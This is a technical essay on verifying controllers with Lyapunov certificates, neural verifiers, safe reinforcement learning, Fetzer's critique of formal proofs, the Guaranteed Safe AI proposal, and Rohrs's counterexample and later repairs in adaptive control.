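At c = 13 the rate equals −2·(x1 − 5·x2)² − 2·x2², so V decreases at every state except the equilibrium. A small neural network replaces the single number c with about a thousand weights, and nobody can complete the square by hand.

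Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. They build V to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any weights, so only the decrease condition needs checking. Earlier groups ran a slow, exact solver in every round of training to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues start from random states and follow the gradient towards larger violations, which takes much less computation, and run the exact check once, after training.

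### Checking a whole region

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. With c = 12.4 in the vessel example, V rises only where x1 is between about 4.55 and 5.45 times x2. This wedge covers 1.1 per cent of all directions, so a search of 100 states in random directions would miss it about one time in three.

A proof has to cover the infinitely many states between the samples, and verifiers do this with bounds. Take the rule x(t+1) = ½x² + ½x again, with V = x², and consider all states from 0.2 to 0.4. The next state is at most 0.28, so the next V is at most 0.0784. The current V is at least 0.04. These bounds don't settle whether V falls, so the verifier splits the interval:

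- From 0.2 to 0.3, the next V is at most 0.038 and the current V is at least 0.04.
- From 0.3 to 0.4, the next V is at most 0.0784 and the current V is at least 0.09.

V therefore decreases from every state in the interval. Verifiers for neural networks use the same *branch-and-bound* procedure with tighter bounds, which they pass through the network layer by layer. Yang and colleagues use one such verifier, α,β-CROWN.

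Splitting fails next to the equilibrium because, on any interval from 0 to h, the smallest current V is zero and the largest possible next V is positive, however small h is. Rearranging the condition before bounding it solves this. For this rule, the change in V is x²·(¼(1 + x)² − 1), and the factor in brackets is below −0.69 whenever x is within 0.1 of zero. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, use a similar rearrangement for systems with many variables, and note that some earlier checks left out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

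According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier accepts only a box of states as input, whereas the proof concerns a sublevel set. Yang and colleagues therefore have it check that, at every state in the box, either V is at or above the chosen level, or V falls and the next state stays inside the box. Requiring the next state to stay inside the box excludes the jump over the boundary that can invalidate discrete-time proofs.

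This also enlarges the region one can certify. Suppose two variables each shrink by a tenth per step, the box is a square of side 2, and V is the squared distance from its centre. The older method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which has an area of 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4.

### What the solvers have certified

The work by Liu and colleagues appeared in the journal *Automatica* in 2025. It aims at the entire region of attraction, using a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov. Massera's V grows to infinity at the edge of that region. Zubov's function W instead reaches exactly 1 there, and it satisfies an equation of the form

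W' = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium. For the system x' = −x + x³, which has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, the function W = x² satisfies the equation with Ψ = 2x². The states with W below 1 are those between −1 and 1, which is the whole region of attraction of 0.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to satisfy Zubov's equation at 300,000 random states. They used dReal, a solver that checks inequalities over continuous ranges, to find the highest level of W at which the decrease condition still holds. A perfect solution would allow levels up to 1. The certified levels for three two-variable systems were 0.90, 0.64 and 0.74.

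For an oscillator with mild nonlinearity, the network's certified set covered 95.6 per cent of the true region, compared with 94.2 per cent for a standard method that restricts V to polynomials. For a model of two generators on a power grid, the figures were 82.5 and 18.5 per cent. For a ten-variable system, a simple quadratic V certified a larger region than the network did.

| System | State variables | Time to check | Source |
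|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, mild nonlinearity | 2 | 16 minutes | Liu and colleagues |
| Two generators on a grid | 2 | 56 minutes | Liu and colleagues |
| Ten linked oscillators | 20 | 12.9 hours | Liu and colleagues |
| Pendulum, all variables measured | 2 | 33 seconds | Yang and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane, all variables measured | 6 | 1.1 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 hours | Yang and colleagues |

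The times aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used a 2020 laptop and Yang and colleagues used graphics processors. The 20-variable result also relied on the system's structure. Each oscillator has two variables and weak links to a few others, so Liu and colleagues could train a small neural network for each oscillator and check the system piece by piece. They still call checking neural networks with solvers a bottleneck.

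The lidar drone is also the more demanding case because its controller doesn't know the drone's state and has to estimate it from six distance readings, so the proof covers the estimation error too. Yang and colleagues describe this as the first certificate of its kind. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that only the starting state is uncertain. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) lists wind gusts as future work. It also quotes Sicun Gao, an outside expert, who calls scalability "the key bottleneck".

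Researchers have trained V for larger systems without checking it over a whole region. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) trained V for a simulated seven-joint robot arm with 35 state variables, but they list a verified region of attraction among the open problems. In a 2026 review of the field, Kushwaha and Biron still see systems with many variables or incomplete measurements as the main barrier to deployment.

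Checkers can contain errors too. Yang and colleagues examined an earlier group's verification of a six-variable aircraft model and found that the code had skipped parts of the region. The verification failed once the code was corrected.

In the *Automatica* paper, Liu and colleagues certified that the solutions of given equations converge. The systems they studied have fixed equations and no neural controller, and they name control inputs and disturbances as a next step. The University of Waterloo makes a broader claim, that its tools offer a way to confirm that AI controllers can manage complex systems safely.

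### Lyapunov functions in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the controller changes with experience, so a proof about one fixed controller is not enough. Three influential methods deal with this by making different assumptions.

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Perkins and Barto have the designer pick a function V and allow only actions that lower it by at least a fixed amount until the system reaches a goal region. If V starts at 10 and every allowed action lowers it by at least 0.5, the system arrives within 20 steps, whichever allowed actions the learner chooses. The theorem assumes nothing about the learning algorithm, but the designer must know the physics well enough to show that every allowed action lowers V by the required amount.

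In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp and colleagues let the learner improve an uncertain model. A statistical method gives a range for the next state, and the learner treats a state as safe only if V decreases for every next state in that range. It collects data inside the certified region, which narrows the ranges and lets the region grow. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the ranges with high probability, that there is a known limit on how fast the dynamics vary between neighbouring states, and that a safe controller is available at the start. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

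*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow et al., 2018) uses "Lyapunov" in a different sense. Its V is an upper limit on the expected cost still to come, such as the number of collisions. A policy that respects this limit at every state keeps the total expected cost within a budget. The method needs an initial policy that already meets the budget, and its exact guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged when neural networks approximate V. Because the guarantee is about an average, a budget of one collision per run permits a policy that collides 100 times in one run out of 100 and never in the others.

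Kushwaha and Biron report that the field has moved decisively since 2017 towards methods that learn without a model of the system. They say the open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether a certificate remains valid when a network only approximates it and the system enters states unlike those in the training data.

### A learned shield for adaptive control

Cirrincione and Fagiolini combine several of these ideas with a standard adaptive controller for robot arms, whose proof has the same structure as the scalar one given earlier. A learned policy adds a correction to the joint torques, one network computes V, and another models friction.

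A *shield* checks each torque before the motors receive it. For a robot arm, V changes at the rate a + b·τ, where τ is the list of torques and the shield calculates a and b from V and the model. If the proposed torque wouldn't make V fall at the required rate, the shield replaces it with the nearest torque that would. This takes one short formula. Four theorems support the design:

| Conclusion | Main assumption | In the implementation |
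|---|---|---|
| A permitted torque always exists | Where torque has no effect on V (b = 0), V already falls fast enough by itself | Checked on stored states where b is small |
| V falls exponentially | The model is exact and the state stays in a bounded region | The model is learned |
| V falls despite model errors | The shield's safety margin covers the largest model error in the region | Training estimates an average error |
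| Training converges | The policy learns fastest, V more slowly, and the weight on violations most slowly, with all rates shrinking | Listed rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.02, in the opposite order |

Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge most of these gaps, but not the reversed order of the learning rates. The three updates work on different scales, so the listed rates don't fully determine which is fastest, but they don't support the theorem's assumption either.

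The second theorem has a more basic problem. Its state contains the joint angles and velocities as well as the tracking errors, and V is at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the state. V can tend to zero only if the arm comes to rest with all angles and tracking errors at zero, which requires the path to settle there too. In the experiments the arm follows a sinusoidal path, so V could not tend to zero even with perfect tracking. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore eventually fail on any path that keeps moving.

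A further result, meant to extend the decrease condition from samples to a whole region, bounds the worst violation by the average violation over N random states plus a term that vanishes as N grows. Suppose the region is an interval of length 1 and the violation has a single triangular peak of height 1 and width 0.2. The average approaches 0.1 as N grows, but the worst violation is 1, so the bound fails for large N. The bound should use the largest sampled violation instead of the average. Even with that correction, covering a region with samples becomes impractical in many dimensions, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini describe their bound as vacuous above ten state variables.

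The experiments had mixed results. A simulated two-joint arm carried payloads of up to 1.5 kg. With the safety margin for model errors switched off, the typical tracking error at 0.4 kg, where training had concentrated, fell from 0.417 to 0.247 radians, and most of the gain came from the learned V. With a margin of 0.5, the error was 0.443, so the version closest to the third theorem did worse than the original controller.

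With no payload, the typical error was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the original controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to the shield's formula, which divides the violation by the size of b. If b has size 0.001, a false violation of 0.01 caused by rounding produces a torque of 10 newton-metres, as large as the biggest correction the policy can make. The theorem distinguishes only between zero and nonzero b, and it assumes exact arithmetic, which has no rounding errors.

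On the seven-joint arm, the shielded controller's error was 1.7 per cent higher than that of a baseline with an exact model, and the shield intervened in about a third of the steps. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the shield kept intervening in about 70 per cent of the steps, whatever reward the policy received, because V had adapted to the old policy and penalized departures from it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini recommend retraining V from scratch whenever the task changes, which is a drawback for an adaptive system.

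### Fetzer's argument

Better engineering could close many of these gaps, but not the one the philosopher James Fetzer described in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Although he was writing about proofs that computer programs are correct, his argument applies to any certificate.

Fetzer concluded that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical system will perform. A proof's conclusion about an abstract machine is certain because the premises define how the machine works. When the proof is applied to a physical machine, the same premises become claims about what the device will do when it runs, and only observation can support them. Observation covers a finite number of past cases, so the conclusion about the device can never be more certain than this evidence allows.

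De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program proofs in 1979 for a different reason. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody does this with thousands of lines of tedious verification. Automatic checking largely answers that objection, since a solver can check long proofs that nobody would read. It doesn't answer Fetzer's, because the solver's proof still depends on the same premises.

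Of the six premises of the safety argument, a solver can establish that V is zero only at the target and that every update of the model lowers V. It follows that the model converges. The calculation does not check whether the state and rule capture the system, whether the deployed system obeys the rule, or whether the target is safe.

*LILAD* (Jena, Li and Xie, 2025) illustrates the difference. It trains a network that predicts how a system will evolve, together with a V that adapts to each new system from a short sample of its behaviour. If a predicted next state would not lower V enough, the method shrinks the prediction until it does. This correction is reasonable if every system being modelled is already stable, as the paper assumes.

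Suppose the premise fails and the real error grows by a tenth per step. Let V be the squared error, which the method requires to fall by a tenth per step. Even if the network predicts the growth correctly, the method multiplies the prediction by 0.86 to meet this requirement. The certificate stays valid for the model throughout, and after ten steps the model's error is 0.59 times its starting value, while the real error is 2.6 times its own.

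The measured state can also be incomplete. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) study friction that depends on an unmeasured memory of recent motion in a companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*. The measured angles and velocities then do not determine what happens next, and standard adaptive controllers lose their convergence guarantees. Their controller takes its gains from a network that reads a short history of the motion. At the two shorter memory lengths they tested, a one-layer network tracked better than a deeper network that also read a history. At the longest, this advantage vanished, and four of the one-layer network's ten training runs diverged or ended in a policy that ignored the payload.

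### Replies to Fetzer

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn the publication of Fetzer's article, and many readers objected that verification researchers had never claimed certainty about hardware. The logician Jon Barwise, who reviewed the dispute in 1989, thought the distinction between a mathematical model and the thing it models was worth insisting on, and coined the term "fallacy of identification" for confusing the two.

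Another reply was to extend the proofs down toward the hardware. In 1989 researchers at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, published a chain of proofs that led from a simple programming language to the gate-level design of a microprocessor. This replaces the broad assumption that the computer executes programs correctly with a narrower one about its logic gates, which engineers can test thoroughly. Control engineers can likewise narrow their assumptions about sensors and motors, although friction and wind are harder to specify than a logic gate.

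Testing can measure how much proofs help in practice. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler they tried. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The group found no wrong output from CompCert's latest version at the time, after about six years of computing time.

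A 2017 study of three verified distributed systems by Fonseca and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They found 16 bugs, which came from mistaken assumptions about things outside the verified code, such as the network, the operating system or the specification. None were in the protocols the proofs covered.

Both results support Fetzer's distinction but not his pessimism. The proofs almost completely removed one class of errors, and the remaining errors were in the assumptions. But compilers are a favourable case, because they interact mostly with other software whose behaviour is documented.

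### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In 2024 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a family of methods with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
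- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The lidar drone is a small example, with its equations of motion as the world model, convergence to steady flight as the specification and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the proposal, also helped write FOSSIL, a tool that uses counterexamples to construct neural Lyapunov functions.

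Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the world model is the weak point. For the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered pathogen, the model would have to cover biology and human behaviour, for which no adequate equations exist. Even with good equations, prediction would require measuring the current state of the world in more detail than anyone can. He also doubted that outsiders could check a proof about a physical system as easily as a mathematical proof, because someone would have to keep inspecting the system to confirm that it still matches its description.

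Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and experts put the chance that the model omits something important at 5 per cent. The upper limit on the probability of harm is then just over 5 per cent. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change that limit, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is incomplete.

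The proposal's defenders answer that a world model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting everything, and can support a proof that holds for all of them. In a simple example, a drone's position relative to its target follows x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + w, where w is the push from gusts and is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. A drone that starts within 0.2 of its target then stays within 0.2, and nobody has to forecast the gusts to prove it. The proof still depends on the limit of 0.1, but years of wind measurements plus a margin can give a number that engineers would accept.

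They also point out that designers can choose what to model. Proving that a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list requires a model of the machine, not of the human body. The list may still be incomplete, which is Dickson's objection applied to the specification. Nora Ammann, another co-author, replied to critics in early 2025 that the guarantees were always relative to a world model, as in other safety engineering, and that the aim is to state assumptions openly so that people can examine them.

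AI could make proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that even an untrusted AI could search for proofs, because a short and simple program can check them. However, this helps mainly with the verifier. Even when a very capable system finds the proof, measurements are still needed to show that the proof's world model matches the real world.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In 2026, engineers can use public tools and a tutorial to combine all three components for systems that a few equations describe. The certified examples above are all simulations with at most 20 variables, so Dickson's doubts about scale stand for now. His doubts about physical guarantees in general are weaker, since conservative models can support useful limits wherever engineers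 can measure what the proof assumes.

### Monitoring a proof's assumptions

A system can check some of the assumptions about the world behind its guarantee while it runs. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, systematically derives such a check from a model that has a safety proof. The check compares each observed change of state with the changes the model allows. If an observation doesn't fit, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Mitsch and Platzer prove that passing the check implies agreement with the model, apart from measurement error. Aircraft researchers have built related monitors for adaptive flight controllers.

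For the drone in gusts, the monitor calculates w = x(t+1) − x(t)/2 after each step. If the drone moves from 0.2 to 0.35, then w was 0.25 and the assumed limit of 0.1 is wrong. By then the drone has left the region covered by the safety proof. The fallback has to work from outside that region, which requires a second proof with a larger limit or spare room around the drone.

Monitoring the assumption can reveal problems that don't show in the system's performance. In the earlier example of drift, a constant disturbance of 0.1 made an adaptive gain grow without limit while the tracking error kept shrinking. The proof assumed x' = c·x + u, with c unknown. If engineers know that |c| is at most 2, then |x' − u| cannot exceed 2|x| under that assumption. When the gain is −4.2, x is about 0.03, so the limit is about 0.06, but x' − u is about 0.13. The monitor would raise an alarm long before the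 gain reached −32, provided it could measure x' accurately enough.

The choice of state limits what a monitor can detect. If the model leaves out the vessel's pressure, or the harmful messages that a filter's classifier misses, every observation can fit the model while the harm grows. Detecting that harm requires an independent measurement, such as having people read a random sample of the messages the filter lets through.

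## How small modelling errors defeated proven adaptive controllers

By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers drive the tracking error to zero for a broad class of linear plants. The proofs relied on the designer knowing how complicated the plant is. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues simulated a plant slightly more complicated than the designer had assumed, and the controller made it unstable.

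### The assumption about the plant's order

Numbers called *poles* describe how a linear plant moves when nothing drives it. A pole at −3 gives a motion that decays as e^(−3t), and a complex pair of poles gives an oscillation. The number of poles is the plant's order.

All the proofs assume that the designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order and its exact relative degree, which measures how indirectly the input affects the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, object that no physical plant has a known order, because motors, sensors and bending structures add fast motions that models describe badly. In the simplest design, the assumptions about order and relative degree ensure that the plant is positive real when the controller's gains are at their ideal values. Its output then never lags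 a sinusoidal input by more than a quarter of a cycle, but one neglected fast motion can break this condition.

Their example has a designer who believes the plant is y' = −y + 2u, with a single pole at −1. In the real plant the input first passes through a fast extra stage with output v:

v'' + 30v' + 229v = 229u and y' = −y + 2v.

The extra stage has poles at −15 ± 2i, so its motions die out about 15 times as fast as those of the modelled stage. It passes constant inputs unchanged. It adds only 7.5 degrees of lag to a sinusoidal input at 1 radian per second, but at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second) it adds 94 degrees, bringing the plant's total lag to 180 degrees, or half a cycle.

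The controller is the standard one with two adjustable gains, u = k_y·y + k_r·r, and the reference model is y_m' = −3y_m + 3r. The gains start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which is already a good setting for the real plant. If the gains stayed there, the slowest motion would decay at a rate of 3.02, almost exactly the reference model's rate of 3, and the output would settle within 1 per cent of a constant command.

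With fixed gains, the designer's model is stable whenever k_y is below 0.5, however negative it gets. By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the real plant is stable only for k_y between −17.03 and 0.5.

### The runs

The 1982 paper and its journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), share the first two runs but differ in the disturbances added to the measured output.

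| Version | Command r | Disturbance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| Both | 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 1982 | 0.3 | 0.00000559 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 1982 | 0.3 | 0.000008 sin 5t | unstable |
| 1982 | 0 | 0.000003, constant | unstable |
| 1985 | 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 1985 | 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable |
| 1985 | 0 | 3, constant | unstable |

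The 1982 result looked especially alarming because the disturbances were only a few millionths. Disturbances that small are hard to reconcile with the journal version, in which Rohrs and colleagues state that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output.

We can check the rule for the constant disturbance d with a zero command. The measured output settles at d/(1 − 2k_y), and k_y falls at a rate equal to the square of this value, so k_y takes about 7,200/d² seconds to fall from −0.65 to the stability limit. For d = 3, that is 800 seconds, which fits the journal version's run of 1,120 seconds. For d = 0.000003, it is 25 million years. A misprint or a numerical error in the 1982 simulations seems more likely than a real effect from so small a disturbance.

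Any constant disturbance, however small, still eventually causes instability in this example, but how long it takes matters in practice. A disturbance of 0.1 would take about eight days, and one of 0.01 more than two years.

### Phase reversal and parameter drift

The first run fails through *phase reversal*. The update rules are k_y' = −y·e and k_r' = −r·e, so each multiplies the error by another signal and integrates the product. If the error is a·sin ωt and the other signal is c·sin ωt, their product averages ac/2, so the gain changes steadily in one direction. The controller multiplies this gain by the signal again, producing a sinusoidal input of growing amplitude. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator because a bounded error leads to an unbounded output.

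The growing input normally reduces the error. At 16.1 radians per second, however, the plant delays the input by half a cycle, reversing its sign, so it adds to the error instead. The larger error speeds up the adaptation, and eventually the loop becomes unstable.

No fixed gains could have removed this error, because at 16.1 radians per second the real plant's response is either exactly in phase with the command or 180 degrees out of phase, whatever the values of k_y and k_r. The reference model's response lags the command by 79 degrees at that frequency.

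The second mechanism is the *parameter drift* described earlier, which needs only a lasting disturbance of any frequency. The earlier model had no fast poles and tolerated any negative gain, but here k_y eventually passes the stability limit of −17.03. When the disturbance is constant, the measured error shrinks about fifteenfold before k_y reaches that limit, so the controller seems to improve until shortly before it fails.

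According to Rohrs and colleagues, filtering the plant's output doesn't solve the problem, and filtering the error only moves the dangerous input to a lower frequency.

### The reply by Åström and Anderson

The early conclusions were sweeping. In his thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) wrote that "instability will set in with a high probability" in practical designs. The conference paper concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious alternatives to other methods of control.

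Karl Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control at Lund, replied in a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted the simulations but thought the infinite-gain argument was incomplete. A constant command is persistently exciting for only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two, so disturbances can move the gains to a pair of values that makes the system unstable, as happens in bursting.

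With a sinusoidal command, the two gains have a definite resting point, which depends on the frequency. For a pure sinusoid, we can calculate the fixed gains at which the real plant matches the reference model exactly:

| Frequency, radians per second | k_y | k_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.26 | 1.69 |
| 8 | −5.11 | 1.28 |
| approaching 16.1 | approaching −17.03 | approaching 0 |

A slow command leads to gains close to −1 and 1.5, the ideal values for the designer's simple model. As the frequency approaches 16.1, the matching gains approach the stability limit. This supports Åström's advice to excite the plant at low frequencies, strongly enough to outweigh high-frequency inputs and noise. If the designer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, add a test signal or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data",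 and noted that several working adaptive systems already used such measures.

Brian Anderson, who had analysed bursting, made the related objection that positive realness is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The run at 8 radians per second illustrates this, because it remained stable even though it violated the condition, as the run at 16.1 did.

Lack of excitation explains the runs with constant commands but not the first run, whose command contains a constant and a strong sinusoid and is persistently exciting for both gains. Rohrs and colleagues made this point in 1985, calling excitation part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff" and warning that it must be concentrated at low frequencies. They also softened their conclusion, saying that designers should consider the existing algorithms only where they can guarantee stable control, for example by switching to a backup controller.

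Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, put the disagreement on a precise footing. They studied adaptation that is much slower than the plant, for a plant that is stable when its gains are fixed. Let H(ω) be the response of this fixed system at frequency ω. Its real part is positive where the output lags by less than a quarter of a cycle and negative where it lags by between a quarter and three quarters. Slow adaptation is stable if

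Σ (signal energy at ω) × Re H(ω) > 0,

and for a single gain it is unstable if the sum is negative. At Rohrs's starting gains, the real part is positive below 4.1 radians per second. It is 1 for constant signals and −0.17 at 8 radians per second. If the controller adjusted one gain driven by the signal 1 + A·sin 8t, adaptation would be stable for A = 3, where the sum is 0.24, and unstable for A = 4, where it is −0.35.

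The criterion is much weaker than positive realness, which requires the real part to be positive at every frequency. But it shows that persistent excitation and arbitrarily slow adaptation together don't guarantee stability.

Rohrs and colleagues were right that the published theorems did not cover any physical plant and that this gap could cause failures. Their evidence did not show that failure was probable in practice, which would have required knowing what commands and safeguards working systems used.

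### The same failure in iterative learning

Three decades later, Altın and Barton used Rohrs's plant to test *adaptive iterative learning control* in *Rohrs' Example Revisited*. The algorithm updates the controller's gains rather than the commands, which the iterative learning control described earlier corrects. It updates the gains separately for each moment of the movement, by adding the error at that moment multiplied by another signal. The convergence proof uses a Lyapunov function that never rises from one repetition to the next, and assumes that the relative degree is one.

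Each repetition lasted five seconds:

| Command | Disturbance | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2 sin 4t | none | fell for 2 repetitions, then grew; the simulation broke down at the ninth |
| 1 | none | fell for 3 repetitions, then grew |
| 0 | 1, constant | fell until the ninth repetition, then grew |
| 0.1 | 0.01 sin 8t | fell for about 25 repetitions, then grew |
| 0.1 | 0.1 sin 4t | kept falling after an initial transient, over 100 repetitions |

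In the first case, the error fell steadily once Altın and Barton removed the two fast poles. In the second, the ordinary adaptive controller had already tracked the constant command well, but learning destroyed this performance. The algorithm tried to remove the remaining error in the first moments of each movement, which required fast reactions that the real plant couldn't deliver.

The disturbance in the stable case was ten times as large as in the fourth case but had half the frequency, so frequency mattered more than size. The stable case ran for 100 repetitions, which doesn't prove that it stays stable, since the belt drive that Longman's group tested became visibly unstable only after about 2,650.

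The convergence theorem held throughout Longman's robot simulation, even though the error grew to 10⁵¹ before vanishing. In Altın and Barton's simulations, the theorem no longer applies, so there is no reason to expect the error to come back down. A filter prevents growing errors in ordinary iterative learning control, but it may not help here. Altın and Barton note that filters have generally proved ineffective or even harmful in adaptive feedback, apart from some recent designs, and they expect similar difficulties in this case.

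### Repairs and their costs

Most repairs limit how far the gains can move. Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that these repairs achieve robustness by giving up the ideal property that the tracking error tends to zero. They guarantee only that the error is ultimately bounded.

| Repair | Change to the update rule | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
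| Dead zone | No adaptation while the error is small | Errors inside the zone can remain; needs a limit on the disturbance |
| Leakage | A steady pull of the gains towards zero | A lasting error, even without a disturbance |
| Projection | The gains cannot leave a chosen range | Needs a range known to contain the ideal gains |
| Slower adaptation | A smaller adaptation gain | Larger and longer initial errors |

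The dead zone follows from the Lyapunov calculation. With a disturbance of at most d, the scalar controller from earlier has V' ≤ −a·e² + |e|·d. This bound is negative only when |e| exceeds d/a, so the controller adapts only then. If the true disturbance is larger than the designer assumed, the controller can keep adapting while V rises, and drift can return.

*Leakage* adds a term −σθ to the update rule, where σ is a small positive number. With an adaptation gain of 1, the calculation then gives

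V' ≤ −½(a·e² + σp²) + ½(d²/a + σθ*²).

V therefore falls whenever the errors are large enough for the first bracket to exceed the second. When the errors are smaller, V may rise. In the worked case with a = 1, d = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and an ideal gain θ* of −2, V falls whenever e² + 0.01p² exceeds 0.05. The gain now settles at −1.75, whereas without leakage it drifted to −32 after a million time units. The tracking error settles at 0.13.

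The proof guarantees much less. V can be as high as 2.5 inside the region where it may rise, which allows a tracking error of 2.24, about 17 times the actual error. An engineer who needs the error to stay below 0.5 could not use this bound to show that it will.

A variant called e-modification multiplies the leak by the size of the tracking error, so the leak weakens as tracking improves. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues show in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that both kinds of leakage keep all signals bounded under bounded disturbances. Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle because the disturbance they cause depends on the plant's state, so one cannot assume in advance that the disturbance stays bounded.

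Matsutani and colleagues therefore use *projection*, which stops a gain at the edge of its permitted range. For Rohrs's plant, a range from −5 to 0 would prevent k_y from drifting to −17. Because the gains stay bounded regardless of the error, the rest of the system behaves like a linear one with changing coefficients. They prove that if sensors measure every modelled state and the unmodelled dynamics are weak enough, all signals stay bounded from every starting state.

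Their formula for "weak enough" contains a mistake, however. It relies on a lemma that gives the largest eigenvalue of P, the solution of AᵀP + PA = −qI, as q/(2s), where s is the slowest decay rate of the system. The lemma holds when A is normal, but not in general. For the pressure vessel in the earlier section, with q = 1, the lemma gives 0.5, but the correct value is 8.91. The simplified condition for unmodelled dynamics and the paper's result on time delays depend on the lemma, but the main theorem doesn't.

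Controllers that adapt more slowly can withstand longer delays. Nguyen notes that the *delay margin* of the standard controller, the longest delay it can withstand, tends to zero as the adaptation gain tends to infinity. In one of his examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds makes a fast standard controller unstable. With a damping term he calls optimal control modification, the controller can withstand a delay of 0.28 seconds, but its output settles at 1.5 when the reference model is at 1.

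Nguyen also applied the repair to Rohrs's plant. A parameter ν sets the strength of the damping, and in the limit of fast adaptation the controller acts like a fixed feedback gain of −2/ν. The loop becomes stable once ν exceeds 0.117, which corresponds to the same limiting gain of about −17. With ν = 0.426, the loop would stay stable with up to another 45 degrees of phase lag, and the output would settle about 10 per cent below a constant command. To choose ν this way, Nguyen had to know the fast poles that the original designer had left out.

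### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

*L1 adaptive control* is meant to avoid the trade-off between speed of adaptation and robustness. It places a low-pass filter between the estimate of the unknown dynamics and the control input, so the estimate can change very quickly without sending fast signals to the plant. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) advertise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* explains that the filter lets engineers make adaptation arbitrarily fast while the delay margin stays above a fixed positive value.

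Some leading figures in classical adaptive control disagreed. Jafari, Ioannou and Rudd (2013), in *What is L1 adaptive control*, called published comparisons that favoured L1 control misleading because they didn't show which component caused which effect. Ioannou and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, calculated that, for a simple plant with all states measured, the filter worsens both the performance and robustness bounds compared with the same controller without it. They added that the recommended high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the scheme less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

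Ortega and Panteley show in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control* that the L1 controller with all states measured is exactly a PI controller plus a disturbance that dies out. A *PI controller* responds to the current error and the accumulated past error with fixed gains, so it doesn't adapt.

A scalar version shows why. The L1 controller runs a predictor x̂' = −a·x̂ + u + w, where w is the current estimate of everything unknown. The filter computes the input from u' = −k(u + w − r), where k sets its speed. The predictor equation gives w = x̂' + a·x̂ − u, and substituting this into the filter yields

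u' = −k(x̂' + a·x̂ − r).

The estimate w no longer appears. Integrating gives an input that depends, with fixed gains, on x̂ and on the accumulated value of a·x̂ − r, which is a PI controller. The adaptation affects the input only through the difference between the prediction x̂ and the true state x, and it drives this difference to zero. Ortega and Panteley conclude that if the PI controller can't stabilise the plant, the L1 controller can't either.

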